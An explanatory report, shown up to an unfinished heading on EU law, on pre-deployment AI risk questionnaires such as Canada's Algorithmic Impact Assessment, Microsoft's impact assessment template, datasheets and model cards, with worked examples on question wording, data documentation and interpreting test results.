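# Pre-deployment risk questionnaires for AI systems: what they ask and whether they change engineering

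## What a pre-deployment questionnaire is and where the practice came from

A pre-deployment questionnaire is a fixed set of written questions that a developer or operator answers about an AI system before putting it into use. They cover what the system is for, what it can do, where it fails, what data it was trained on and how it was tested. Companies and governments began adopting these forms around 2018. The usual hope is that people who must write down an answer will investigate first, and that some of them will then change the system, test it further or hold it back.

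Canada's federal government has an unusually well-documented example, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. A department fills it in when it wants to use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a permit. *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Government of Canada, 2025) includes a question about whether "the training and testing data for the system" is "representative of the clients being served". The team answers yes, no or unsure, then fills in a text box. If it answers "yes", it describes how it checked; if "no", it explains why not and what it is doing about it; and if "unsure", it explains why it doesn't know.

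If a questionnaire asks whether the training data represents the people applying for a disability benefit, an engineer who wants to answer yes honestly has to find out who applies (age, region, language, kind of disability), find out whose records are in the data, and compare the two. Some of this information may be missing. Perhaps nobody recorded applicants' first language, or the vendor that owns the training data is reluctant to share it. If the comparison shows a gap, somebody has to decide whether to collect more data, avoid using the system for groups with too few records, or accept the gap and document it. This could easily take weeks, while ticking "unsure" and typing two sentences takes a couple of minutes and also counts as an answer. Much of the argument over whether questionnaires change engineering is about which of these two things people do, and whether anyone later in the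 process objects.

This report defines four terms that the literature uses loosely. An *impact assessment* is a structured process for foreseeing a system's effects on people, often carried out by completing a questionnaire. The International Association for Impact Assessment's definition, quoted in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023), adds that the process has to happen "while there is still an opportunity to modify" the plan, or to drop it. In a *self-assessment*, the people who build or run the system complete the assessment themselves, and most AI questionnaires are of this kind. A *datasheet* records answers to standard questions about a dataset, such as how its creators made it and what others should use it for. A *model card* is a short standard document on a model's intended use (the purpose, users and setting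 its developer had in mind), performance, data and limitations.

A *release gate* is a point at which a named person or body must approve a system before it moves to the next stage. A *forcing function* is a step in a process that stops work until someone has dealt with a given matter. The second term comes from the design theorist Donald Norman, and the original examples are physical. *How To Mistake-Proof the Design*, a US patient-safety guide that draws on Norman's idea, describes pins on hospital gas connectors that prevent anyone from attaching the wrong gas to a regulator, even if they are tired or untrained. A questionnaire has no physical barrier of this kind, so a team can skip it if nobody checks for it before release. A release gate that requires the questionnaire makes the team submit an answer, though not necessarily a good one.

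A questionnaire collects statements, while a test produces new evidence by running the model on inputs and measuring the outputs. The statements may rest on such a test or on very little. The Canadian form includes a question on whether the team has assessed performance for clients who differ in gender, age, race, language or disability. A team that answers "yes" is reporting that it did this assessment, and follow-up questions cover whether it found differences and thinks them justified. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2020) write in *Datasheets for Datasets* that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

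Verification is closer to the job of an outside audit, in which people who did not build the system examine it and check its makers' claims. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) cites a complaint from two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, that people often confuse audits with impact assessments. An audit has a narrower scope, covering how the system works and whether the description of it is accurate, while an assessment is supposed to cover the effects on people too.

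Governments can combine a questionnaire with outside review. In Canada, the answers place a project on one of four impact levels. From the second level up, outside experts must review the project, and the department must publish their review or a plain-language summary before launch (Government of Canada, 2025). The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat instructs departments in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* to be ready to supply documentary evidence on request, but this doesn't show how often anyone requests it.

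### Who asks, and what they can do with the answers

Watkins and colleagues describe any impact assessment as a relationship between an actor, who gives an account of a system, and a forum, which judges the account and can demand changes. How much a question about training data matters depends heavily on who the forum is. For AI systems, there are four candidates for that role.

Sometimes the developer's own company requires the questionnaire. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) reports that Microsoft required an assessment for all its AI products. OpenAI requires a comparable review before it releases its most capable models. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the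 decision. If an answer reveals a problem, the company can order more testing, require a mitigation (a measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe), or delay or cancel the launch. It also has the best access to the facts. But it earns money by releasing products, and several of the assessment methods that Stahl and colleagues reviewed include a warning about this conflict of interest.

A customer has less power over the developer. It can decline to buy, or it can write the answers into the contract so that the vendor faces a penalty if one is false. It is hard to establish how much pressure this puts on developers. Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that large enterprises already favour vendors who can demonstrate disciplined testing and safeguards before release. That is plausible, but it is one analyst's impression, without figures to support it.

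Government bodies that buy or run AI systems can refuse to switch them on. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* in force in late 2024 requires approval from the department's top official for a system at the third impact level, and from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, for one at the fourth. Departments must also publish their final answers to the questionnaire, so journalists and affected people can read them. The government keeps the right to access and test commercial software for an audit, investigation or court case, a right that most private customers lack. In New Zealand, Stats NZ's *Algorithm Impact Assessment User Guide* explains how agencies should complete a questionnaire to meet their commitments under the country's Algorithm Charter. The weakness in both countries is that the government assesses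 its own systems. In Canada, the Treasury Board chooses the penalty for ignoring the directive from the measures that the Financial Administration Act allows.

Finally, a regulator can put questions to companies that it neither owns nor buys from. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) describes proposals from that period that would have let an agency, after receiving a developer's assessment, make the developer consult the people affected, require it to fix harms that a change in design or deployment could reduce, and publish parts of the documentation. The paper treats Canada's form as a limited case, a self-assessment tool for developers.

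### From environmental statements to AI law

The practice is much older than AI. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead. Watkins and colleagues trace the same pattern through privacy, data protection, human rights and fiscal assessments, and find that the same parts recur: a triggering event, a method, assessors, some degree of public access and a forum. They cite a classic study which concluded that the American environmental process smoothed the way for development projects despite its aim of balancing competing interests, and another which found that the World Bank had used environmental assessments to "greenwash" exploitative projects. They also observe that assessing an impact does not necessarily mean addressing a harm. Privacy and data protection assessments are the most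 closely related to the AI questionnaires, and about half of the AI methods that Stahl and colleagues examined refer to legal duties, most often those in the EU's data protection law.

The practice also has roots in engineering. Gebru and colleagues first circulated their datasheets proposal in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where even a cheap capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Dataset users had nothing similar. The datasheets were meant to inform those users and, more importantly for this report, to prompt dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they could still change their process. For this reason, the team worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not want software to fill them in automatically, despite the convenience. Model cards extended the idea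 to trained models in 2019.

Canada developed its form in the same few years but in response to different concerns. The proposal, *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, argues that without public trust the technology would fail, whatever its quality. It cites a 2018 Ipsos poll in which only 28% of Canadians found it acceptable for government to use AI to carry out policies such as those on who may immigrate, and 30% accepted algorithms deciding who gets support such as employment insurance. The directive that made the form compulsory took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply, according to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). An early version of the form, available as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, had around 57 questions. The version current in May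 2026 has 106, with 65 on risks and 41 on what the department is doing about them. Departments complete it at the start of design and again before launch to confirm that the answers match the system they built.

In June 2022 Microsoft publicly released a version of its internal template, which many other researchers and firms copied. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) (RAI is "responsible AI") describes an "abundance" of templates and frameworks. Bogucka and colleagues developed one of them with 14 practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and tied it to the EU's AI Act, a US government risk framework and an international standard (*Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template with AI Practitioners*, 2024). The range of readers has grown less than the number of templates, and *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) notes that most documents of this type still serve communication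 among developers and engineers.

Until recently almost none of this bound the companies that make the most capable models. That changed when the EU's duties for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) began to apply in August 2025 and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act came into force in January 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices line up with the California law and the EU's code of practice. Producing such a document involves much more than ticking boxes. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, outside research, market analyses, consultation with experts and monitoring of released models among the inputs to OpenAI's risk assessments.

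### Thirty-eight methods

The best picture of how varied these forms are comes from Stahl and colleagues, who tried to collect every AI impact assessment in existence. They searched academic databases and the web, wrote to 242 organisations active in AI, and stopped collecting in September 2021 with 181 documents. Most fell away on inspection. Some used AI as an aid in another sort of assessment, an environmental one for instance, and others discussed AI impact assessments without telling the reader how to do one. That left 38, of which sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies, five from civil society groups, five from companies or industry bodies and three from standards and professional organisations. (The company figure probably understates things, since a form that a firm keeps to itself would only have turned up if the firm chose to send it in.)

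The 38 documents include short blog posts, long reports, spreadsheets of scoring criteria and interactive online tools. The datasheets paper is also included, although its questions are about datasets rather than finished systems. Most of the documents have a questionnaire or checklist at their core, often with a numerical score at the end. This is partly because the team kept only documents with a procedure that somebody could follow.

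The 38 methods differ on what the questions should cover. Human rights come up most often, followed closely by bias, fairness and privacy. Fewer methods have a dedicated discussion of safety, meaning harm to people, or security, meaning weaknesses in the system. Accuracy, which many engineers would put first, is among the issues that Stahl and colleagues found only once or twice outside their main categories. The methods also differ on timing. Some are for the start of a project, some for just before an organisation buys a system, and others for every phase of development. One recommendation is to repeat the exercise every couple of years. Only one method separates short-term from medium- and long-term risks.

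The methods rarely mentioned penalties. Most tried to persuade organisations to use them by listing benefits such as better systems, more trust and a competitive edge. These claims came from people recommending their own tool, and Stahl and colleagues thought that measuring whether an assessment has the good effects intended would be "difficult, if not impossible". They also worried that a process which a company runs and publicises by itself would suit a company that wants to look ethical and keep regulators away. More fundamentally, they objected that most of the documents open with the benefits of AI and present the assessment as a way to keep them while managing the downsides, which makes it hard to raise the possibility that the world would be better off without a particular system.

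When Johnson and Heidari looked for forms to study in 2023, they found that many of the best-known ones had been released with no public evaluation of whether they were usable or effective. They chose three, from Canada's Treasury Board, Microsoft and the US government's council of chief information officers. The Canadian and Microsoft forms each carried a statement that their makers had revised them after consulting stakeholders, but as far as Johnson and Heidari could tell, neither maker had published the details.

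## Questions about intended use, capabilities and limitations

Most of the fields in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) are free text, so the answers can range from a careful investigation to half a page of marketing. The template has five sections: the system itself, its intended uses, its possible bad effects, its data, and a summary. A companion guide (Microsoft, 2022) explains what belongs in each field and follows an invented team as it completes the template for HEROS, a system that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital so that staff can allocate beds and administrators can schedule nurses' shifts.

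The June 2022 version appears to be the newest public one, and Microsoft's *Tools and practices* page still offered the template and guide in March 2026. However, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a rewritten version of the internal standard behind the form. It also describes a review process in which employees first answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. It is unclear whether teams still complete the long form.

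### Microsoft's template, box by box

In Section 1, the team describes the system in plain language for a reader who knows roughly how AI works but has never heard of this system. The team also lists the system's features, the places and languages it will be used in, and how customers will run it. Under "system purpose", Microsoft asks how people do the task today and how the system would improve on that. To answer this well for HEROS, somebody has to visit the ward, find out how staff allocate beds now, and count how often a patient has to wait for one.

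The last box in Section 1 is for intended uses, each of which names a user, a task and a setting. The HEROS team first lists every use it can think of, however outlandish, and then classifies them. It marks two as intended uses, in which staff use the predictions to allocate beds in the recovery wing and administrators use them to schedule shifts. It marks staff hacking the system to change the nurses' shifts as misuse. It marks two others as "unsupported", meaning that it can foresee them but isn't designing or testing for them. An insurer could refuse to pay for days beyond the predicted stay, and staff could turn patients away when the system predicts a full ward.

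This matters to engineers because Microsoft defines an intended use as one that the team designs and tests for, so everything on the intended list needs a test. It also gives the team a reason to keep the list short. Turning patients away because the system predicts a full ward is a small step from using it to allocate beds, and a hospital under pressure might well do it. But once the team has called that use unsupported, nobody has to find out how often the prediction of a full ward is wrong. (In the guide, the team sends HEROS for extra review anyway, because it judges all five uses to be sensitive.)

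The team repeats Section 2 for each intended use, beginning with fitness for purpose, where it explains what problem the system solves, why the system would solve it better than the alternatives, and what evidence will show this. Microsoft accepts many kinds of evidence, from experiments and shadowing people at work to marketing reports. A marketing report may show that hospitals want to predict patients' stays, but not that HEROS can do so. To show that, the team would have to run HEROS on past patients whose records were not in the training data and compare its errors with those of the nurses who do the job now.

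A table of stakeholders comes next, with the benefits and harms for each. Microsoft supplies ten prompts for identifying stakeholders, from the people who operate the system to bystanders and hackers. One member of the HEROS team proposes patients as the end users, and a colleague objects that staff operate the system, while patients are the people it makes predictions about. The team also splits the patients into scheduled and emergency cases. Emergency patients have more varied injuries, and some have no medical history on file, so the predictions for them may be less accurate. The engineers can check this by measuring the average error in days for each group.

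One possible harm in the example is to patients from low-income backgrounds, who may have gone home early in the past for financial reasons. HEROS would learn from those records, predict short stays for similar patients and leave them with less access to a bed. The team plans to evaluate the data and the system's performance for this group, and to rethink the design if it finds disparities. Comparing error rates between income groups could make the system look fair, however, because a three-day prediction for a poor patient who leaves after three days counts as correct even if that patient needed five. A better check would compare predictions for richer and poorer patients who have the same operation and similar health, or count how many had to return to the hospital.

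Section 2 also has four questions that the team answers by ticking one description from a list. For example, the options for the role of people range from a system that involves a human only when an alert goes off to one that will not proceed until a person approves.

Section 3 covers limitations, failures and misuse. Microsoft's sample answer for known limitations is that a speech-to-text system will perform poorly in a noisy place where several people are talking. That is true of many such systems, and a team could write it without testing anything. A stronger answer would give the error rate in a quiet room and in a busy café. For HEROS, the obvious conditions to test are emergency admissions and any hospital other than the one that supplied the training data.

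The team lists predictable failures and identifies who each one would harm. Microsoft's example is a filter that blocks suspicious websites. If it blocks a legitimate site, the owner loses traffic, and if it misses a malicious one, it exposes users to harm, which may be worse for children. HEROS could keep patients in hospital longer than necessary, which might put their jobs at risk, or send them home before they have recovered. A good answer would include how often each error happens. The template has no field for this, although Microsoft advises teams in the guide to consider failure rates.

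Microsoft suggests looking for possible misuse by thinking like a hacker, considering what a non-expert might assume about the system, and imagining a very negative news story about it. For instance, someone might work out how to make a website filter flag a competitor's site. The best evidence of this risk would come from trying it and recording how many attempts succeed.

After a section on data, the team gathers all the harms into one table in Section 5, with its first ideas for mitigating each. The timing limits the quality of all these answers. Microsoft told teams in its 2022 standard to complete the form early, typically while defining the product, and the template has them get approvals before development begins. At that point the team has no measured error rate for HEROS, and the "known limitations" it lists are guesses. It can only add measurements in later updates, which it must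 make at least once a year, when it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage.

### The same questions in model cards and a question bank

Model cards include some of the same information for a different reader, usually someone outside the team deciding whether to use a finished model. The 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues has fields for primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. Most of the other fields are about results. The developer states which metrics and test data it used, then reports performance separately for relevant groups and conditions, and for combinations of them. A team that follows the proposal therefore has to support its description of a limitation with measurements.

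CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, instead collected questions that others had written. *QB4AIRA* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2023) extracted 382 questions from five sources, including Microsoft's guide and Canada's form, and merged similar ones, leaving 293. *Responsible AI Question Bank* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total to 245, even though it added 10 questions from the EU's AI Act and 22 from an international standard on managing AI. Questions on human, social and environmental wellbeing fell from 71 to 14, while those on accountability rose from 36 to 57, largely because of the management standard.

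| Subject | Microsoft's template | Model card | CSIRO's bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Who will use the system, for what task, and where | Primary intended uses and users | Whether the team documents the intended purposes |
| Uses to avoid | Uses that the team did not design or evaluate for, or that people should avoid | Out-of-scope uses | Whether law or internal policy restricts any use |
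| Limitations | A description of situations where the system performs badly | Results for each relevant group and condition, plus caveats | Whether conditions in the deployment environment affect performance |
| Evidence of performance | A written case for fitness for purpose | Metrics, test data and results | Whether the developer evaluates the model and documents the evaluation |

Lee and colleagues sorted the bank's many questions into three levels according to who should answer them: executives, managers, and the practitioners who build the system. In their example, the executive's question is whether all users can understand the system's output. The manager's is whether the team designed for interpretability from the start, and the engineer's is whether the team looked for the simplest and most interpretable model that would do the job. An assessor starts with the broad question in a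 category, then either continues to the detailed ones or moves on to the next category. Together, the detailed answers serve as a rough measure for the broad one, so an executive who answers "yes" should be able to point to some engineering work.

However, users may misunderstand the output even if an engineer chooses the simplest possible model and a manager plans for interpretability from the first day. The engineer's and manager's questions are about effort. The executive's question is about the result, so to answer it somebody would have to show users the output and ask what they think it means.

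Lee and colleagues tried the question bank on eight projects at an Australian research organisation. They interviewed each team for an hour and a half using the broader questions, then returned a few months later with the detailed ones. The head of a drug-discovery project had not considered the risks in its agreements with universities over who owned certain chemical formulas until asked. The project leaders could answer questions at every level because they were also researchers, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold in a company, where executives and engineers know different things. Some participants thought there were too many questions, and others were asked questions that didn't apply yet, such as ones about the accuracy of a model that barely existed. In response, Lee and colleagues assigned each question to a stage of development.

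### Open and closed questions

A closed question has fixed answers, such as yes and no, while an open question lets people write their own. "Is it accurate?" is closed, and nearly every team will answer yes, because nearly every system is accurate on something. The open question "Under what conditions does accuracy fall, and by how much?" assumes that accuracy falls somewhere. To answer it, a team has to pick conditions, split its test results by condition and report the difference.

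How much an answer tells the reader can depend on the question's format. Microsoft's guide includes the prompt "Are there conditions in the deployment environment that would affect the system's performance?" to help a team fill in the open box on limitations. Lee and colleagues included the same sentence in their 2023 question bank as a standalone question, where "yes" is a complete answer but gives the reader almost no information.

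Open-ended questions don't guarantee a measurement either. Microsoft's box is for *known* limitations, so a team that has never looked for limitations can truthfully write that it knows of none. The accuracy question includes the phrase "by how much", so a team without a number has to leave a visible gap.

Lee and colleagues concede that relying on yes-or-no questions risks a "checkbox mentality". To counter this, they propose requiring evidence and attaching metrics, which they tried in a version of the question bank for investors. For example, if a company says it has a process for reporting serious AI incidents to outsiders, the investor also looks at how many it has reported. This is an improvement, but counts can be hard to interpret. Zero reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody was checking for incidents. Another metric counts the risk measures a company uses without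 considering their quality, so a company could raise its score by adding ineffective ones.

Closed questions work well for plain facts. For example, Microsoft offers set options for the role of people, and a reviewer can check the answer by opening the software and seeing whether it waits for approval. An open question on the same subject might produce a paragraph about the importance of human oversight. Closed answers are also much quicker to process. Microsoft received nearly 2,500 generative AI cases in the year to June 2026, which probably helps explain why it now starts with a few factual questions.

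### A tool that sorts benefit claims

Suppose that a government department builds a tool to sort claims for disability benefit. It sends claims that look complete to a fast queue, where an officer decides them within days. The rest go to a slow queue, where an officer first writes to the claimant for more documents. At the moment, clerks do this sorting by hand. (This is an invented system with invented figures.)

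*Who will use the tool, for what task, and where?* A weak answer is that staff will use it to process claims more efficiently. A strong answer is that intake clerks at two regional offices will use it to sort new disability claims, typed or handwritten, before an officer reads them. The tool won't approve or refuse claims, and staff shouldn't use it for renewals, appeals or fraud investigations. An engineer can act on the strong answer, for example by testing the tool on handwritten claims from those two offices and making it reject renewals.

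*What evidence shows that it sorts claims better than the clerks do?* The team might write that the vendor reports 91% accuracy. That figure doesn't compare the tool with the clerks, and the vendor may have tested it on a different department's claims. For a strong answer, the team takes 1,000 recent claims, has experienced officers decide where each one belongs, and then has both the clerks and the tool sort them. It reports that the clerks got 860 right and the tool got 910.

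*Under what conditions does accuracy fall, and by how much?* "Performance may vary for unusual claims" is a weak answer that is almost impossible to prove wrong. The team can give a better one by splitting the same 1,000 claims into typed and handwritten ones and reporting the accuracy for each group.

| Type of claim | Number | Clerks correct | Tool correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 800 | 688 (86%) | 752 (94%) |
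| Handwritten | 200 | 172 (86%) | 158 (79%) |
| All | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 910 (91%) |

The tool beats the clerks overall but does worse than they do on handwriting, which the overall figure of 91% doesn't show. If the department uses the tool for typed claims and leaves handwritten ones to the clerks, the total rises to 924, and people without a computer get no worse a service than before.

*What happens to claimants when it is wrong, and how would anyone find out?* The weak answer, that an officer reviews every claim, is true but leaves out the delays and the unrecorded mistakes. The tool makes 48 mistakes on the typed claims. It puts 12 incomplete claims in the fast queue, where an officer notices what is missing within days. It puts 36 complete claims in the slow queue, where they might sit for three weeks while the claimants go without money. The officer who opens one of these claims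 approves it, so the mistake never appears in the records. A strong answer would explain this and include a mitigation, such as having a clerk check a random sample of the slow queue every morning.

The strong answers are also easier to check, since a reviewer can ask to see the 1,000 claims.

### Models without a single intended use

All four answers depend on the tool having one job, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. If people can use the same model to write a wedding speech, check a contract and ask about a rash, there is no specific answer to who will use it, for what task, and where. Later questions become hard to answer too, because a false positive only makes sense in relation to a particular decision, and nobody can tell how much accuracy is enough without knowing what depends on it.

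Microsoft's guide allows a team with a "platform technology" to list one or a few example uses, write "end user" if it can't be more specific about stakeholders, and give a setting as broad as "at work" or "online". This lets the team finish the form, but it will tend to choose uses it has already thought about, and the harm may come from one that never occurred to it.

Forms can instead ask about foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, as the HEROS team did when it included the insurer. Once a product is released, its developer can also see how people use it. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health-related conversations with its Copilot assistant involved someone assessing their own symptoms. Medical questions are therefore a foreseeable use of Copilot, even if a form doesn't list them as an intended one. But a general-purpose model has so many foreseeable uses that someone still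 has to decide which ones to test.

Developers can also prohibit some uses. Microsoft's template has a box for "restricted uses", and the company's Office of Responsible AI maintains the list. A prohibition gives engineers something definite to build and test, because they can send the model forbidden requests and count how many it fulfils. If nobody does this, the prohibition relies on users obeying it. A prohibition also doesn't show how well the model performs at permitted uses.

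The most promising solution is to assess the model once for general dangers and then assess each application built on it. Microsoft's new standard has separate requirements for models, for the platforms on which customers build, and for finished applications. For MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose model, the developers concentrated on broad risks such as harmful content and misuse for cyberattacks. The team behind Copilot Health, an application for medical questions, could be much more specific. It worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain, so it designed the product to ask follow-up questions. A form about a general-purpose model probably wouldn't have led to that design.

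When the assessment is split, the application's builder needs information that only the model's developer can find out. Lee and colleagues wrote questions for this situation, including whether the model's provider assesses the quality of its training data and whether it brings in outside experts. The application team can answer them only from what the provider publishes or agrees to share. Microsoft faces the same problem as a customer. Its standard now has a chapter on using other companies' AI applications, and teams following it start from the original developer's documentation.

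A fixed description of use is even less informative for agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Microsoft argues that the risk now depends heavily on which tools and data an agent can reach, what it remembers and how it chains actions together, and that one-off assessments miss some of this. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) therefore emphasizes agents' identities, their permissions and monitoring their actions. A form can cover some of this with questions about what a system can do, whatever its purpose. For example, Copilot Cowork can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's account. The question "Which actions can it take without the user's approval?" has a definite answer that an engineer can test, even though nobody can list all the tasks people will give it.

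## Questions about training data and testing

The strong answers about the benefit tool all depend on data: the 1,000 claims in the test, and the older claims that the vendor used for training. The best-known questions about data are those in the datasheets proposal. The template by Gebru and colleagues has just over fifty of them, in seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset. More than half are about what the dataset contains and how its creators collected it. Here is one from each group, shortened, with a fault that it could expose in a set of old benefit claims. (The faults are invented.)

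| Group | Example question | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Did the creators have a specific task in mind? | They collected the claims to study fraud, so ordinary claims are scarce |
| Composition | Is the sample representative, and how did they check? | Nearly all the claims are typed |
| Collection | Did they observe the data, get it from people or infer it? | Software guessed each claimant's first language from their surname |
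| Cleaning and labelling | Did they keep the raw data? | Somebody deleted every claim with a missing page |
| Uses | Are there tasks that nobody should use it for? | It contains no renewals, but the department wants to sort those too |
| Distribution | Have outside parties restricted the data? | A hospital supplied medical letters for research only |
| Maintenance | Is there a list of known errors? | The creators corrected 500 labels last year, and the vendor still has the old copy |

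Gaps in a dataset's composition can have large effects. Gebru and colleagues cite three commercial gender classifiers that were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. A developer who had to record how many faces from each group were in the data would at least have known which groups to test, but would still have needed the test to find the error rate.

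A representative sample can still lead to unfair treatment. For example, a file of everyone a company has ever hired accurately represents its hiring, including any prejudice in it. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system because it amplified the technology industry's gender bias. In the datasheet's section on uses, the creators describe anything about the data that could lead to unfair treatment and what a later user could do about it.

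The questions about cleaning matter because cleaning can ruin a dataset. Gebru and colleagues mention text converted into a "bag of words", which keeps the words but discards their order. The result is useless for tasks that depend on word order, and nobody can restore the order if the original text is gone. The damage is worse in the invented claims data, because whoever deleted the claims with missing pages removed many of the incomplete claims that the tool is supposed to catch. The tool could do very well in a test on the remaining claims even if it is bad at catching incomplete ones.

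### Wording and timing

Gebru and colleagues discouraged yes-or-no answers partly to help people decide whether to use the data. "Yes, the sample is representative" is little help to someone at another company, who needs to know which population it represents and how the creators checked.

However, many of the template's questions require a description only after a "yes", so "no" is the easiest answer. One example is "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?" It has the same weakness as Microsoft's box for known limitations. A better version would be "How did you look for errors, and how many did you find?" The question about representativeness is better designed because the dataset's creators must explain either answer, as on Canada's form.

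Creators answer each group of questions when they finish that stage of the work. Questions about licences and contact addresses can wait until then, but for others the early reading that the proposal recommends is essential. Several of these are about whether people knew that someone was collecting their data, whether they consented, in what words, and whether they could change their minds later. A team that first sees these questions after collecting 20,000 records has missed the chance to ask permission beforehand. Similarly, if the claim form has no box for first language, the team will never be able to report accuracy by language, though adding the box would have taken almost no work.

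This advice suits people who set out to make a dataset. A government department usually has records that it gathered over many years to run a service, so a datasheet comes too late to change the collection. An engineer can still use it to see what is missing. Researchers have tested by experiment whether engineers who receive a datasheet notice more.

### Reading a test result

A vendor might answer a question about testing with "94% accurate on 1,000 cases". That figure could combine 864 correct results out of 900 for one group of people (96%) with only 76 out of 100 for another (76%). So the first thing to ask for is the accuracy for each group and the number of cases tested.

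The number of cases matters because it determines how uncertain the 76% is. Testing another 100 people from the same group would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual margin of error, at the 95% level, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of cases. Here that is 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24/100), or about 0.08, so the system's true accuracy for this group could easily be anywhere from 68% to 84%. For the group of 900, the margin is only a little over one point. The test shows that the system is worse for the smaller group, because luck is very unlikely to produce a gap of 20 points, but it gives only a rough idea of how much worse.

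Suppose the customer had required at least 80% accuracy for every group. The measured 76% is too low, but 80% is within the margin, so the test doesn't settle whether the system falls short. If the team tested 500 people from this group and still got 76%, the range would end just below 80%. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases. Splitting the data widens it, so if the team divides the 100 people into five age bands of 20, the margin for each band is around 19 points, which is too wide to be much use.

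A question about thresholds should come before the test. The team writes down the minimum result for each group and what it will do if a result is too close to that minimum to be conclusive. If it waits until it has seen a result of, say, 76%, someone may well set the threshold at 75% so that the system passes.

The overall figure also depends on who was in the test. The smaller group made up 10% of the test, but if it makes up 40% of the system's users, overall accuracy falls to 88% without any change to the software. A vendor that tested on its own customers' data may have had a very different mix of people from the next buyer's.

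Accuracy may be the wrong measure. If one claim in fifty is fraudulent, software that never flags a claim is 98% accurate but catches no fraud. A customer would learn more from the share of fraudulent claims the software catches and the share of its flags that are false alarms.

Who ran the test also matters. A vendor can try several measures on several datasets and report the most flattering combination without writing anything untrue. An outside tester using new cases from the customer has less reason to do this, though outside testing costs more.

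Even an honest tester can get a misleading result if the training data included test items, or very similar ones, because the system may have memorized the answers. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 claims in a test come from people whose earlier claims, with many of the same documents, were in the training set. The tool gets 99% of those right and 86% of the others. The vendor reports 90% accuracy, but new claimants can expect 86%. To prevent this, the team can put all of a person's claims in either the training set or the test set, or train on older claims and test on newer ones. The datasheet questions about redundancies and recommended splits help here, since duplicate records can easily cause leaks.

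A team can also spoil a test without copying any items. If it tries twenty versions of a model on the same test and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is partly luck. The team needs one set of cases for choosing between versions and a final set that it hasn't used for any decision. The EU's AI Act includes this idea when it defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation of the AI system" (reproduced in *Article 10 Data and data governance*).

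### Testing in working conditions

The tests described so far all use stored data, whereas real-world testing uses actual users or working conditions. The US Defense Department's *Responsible AI Toolkit* has questions about real-world testing. In the version online in September 2025, one question in the deployment part is whether operational testing has shown that the system "works in an operational context, on the operational hardware".

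A model that spots vehicles in drone video might find 95% of them when tested on stored video in a data centre. The drone's computer is much less powerful, so engineers may have to compress the model to fit, which can change its answers. The model might also take two seconds to process each frame on the drone, by which time the vehicle has moved. Besides these hardware problems, the model has to cope with its operational context, which includes smoke, vibration, a dirty lens and an operator at the end of a twelve-hour shift.

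This question is weak because it is yes-or-no, and a developer could truthfully answer "yes" after one sunny afternoon at a test range. A reviewer should also ask how long the test lasted, what the conditions were, and how the results compared with those on stored video.

The *RAI Toolkit* is more thorough about the people who will use the system. In the development section, teams identify possible sources of human error, plan how to evaluate operators' performance, and consider whether anyone has measured operators' justified confidence in the system. Before deployment, they set up training on the system's limitations and errors, then evaluate whether it succeeded, which is valuable because people can attend a course without learning from it.

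Another of the toolkit's questions is about plans for a traceability matrix, a table that matches each version of a model with its test results. Engineers often change a model after testing it, and a good result for version 3 doesn't show that version 4 works. A separate question is whether the team and its vendor have budgeted for this work, including testing people and machines together, monitoring the system, and eventually retiring it. This may be one of the most practical questions on the form, since unfunded tests probably won't happen.

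Stored data can't stand in for all this because it was recorded at another time and place. Gebru and colleagues warn that a model is unlikely to perform well if the setting where people use it doesn't match the data behind it. In the benefits office, the mismatch might be an old scanner that blurs every page. Other problems arise only once people start using the system. After a month of good results, the clerks may stop checking its decisions. Claimants may learn which phrases get them into the fast queue. People who give up halfway through the form aren't in a file of completed claims, so no test on that file will include them.

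Real-world tests are often too small to rule out rare failures. If a system gets through 300 independent trials without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials.) Real-world tests also expose people to a system that hasn't been fully checked, which is one reason to regulate these tests by law.

### What EU law requires of high-risk systems

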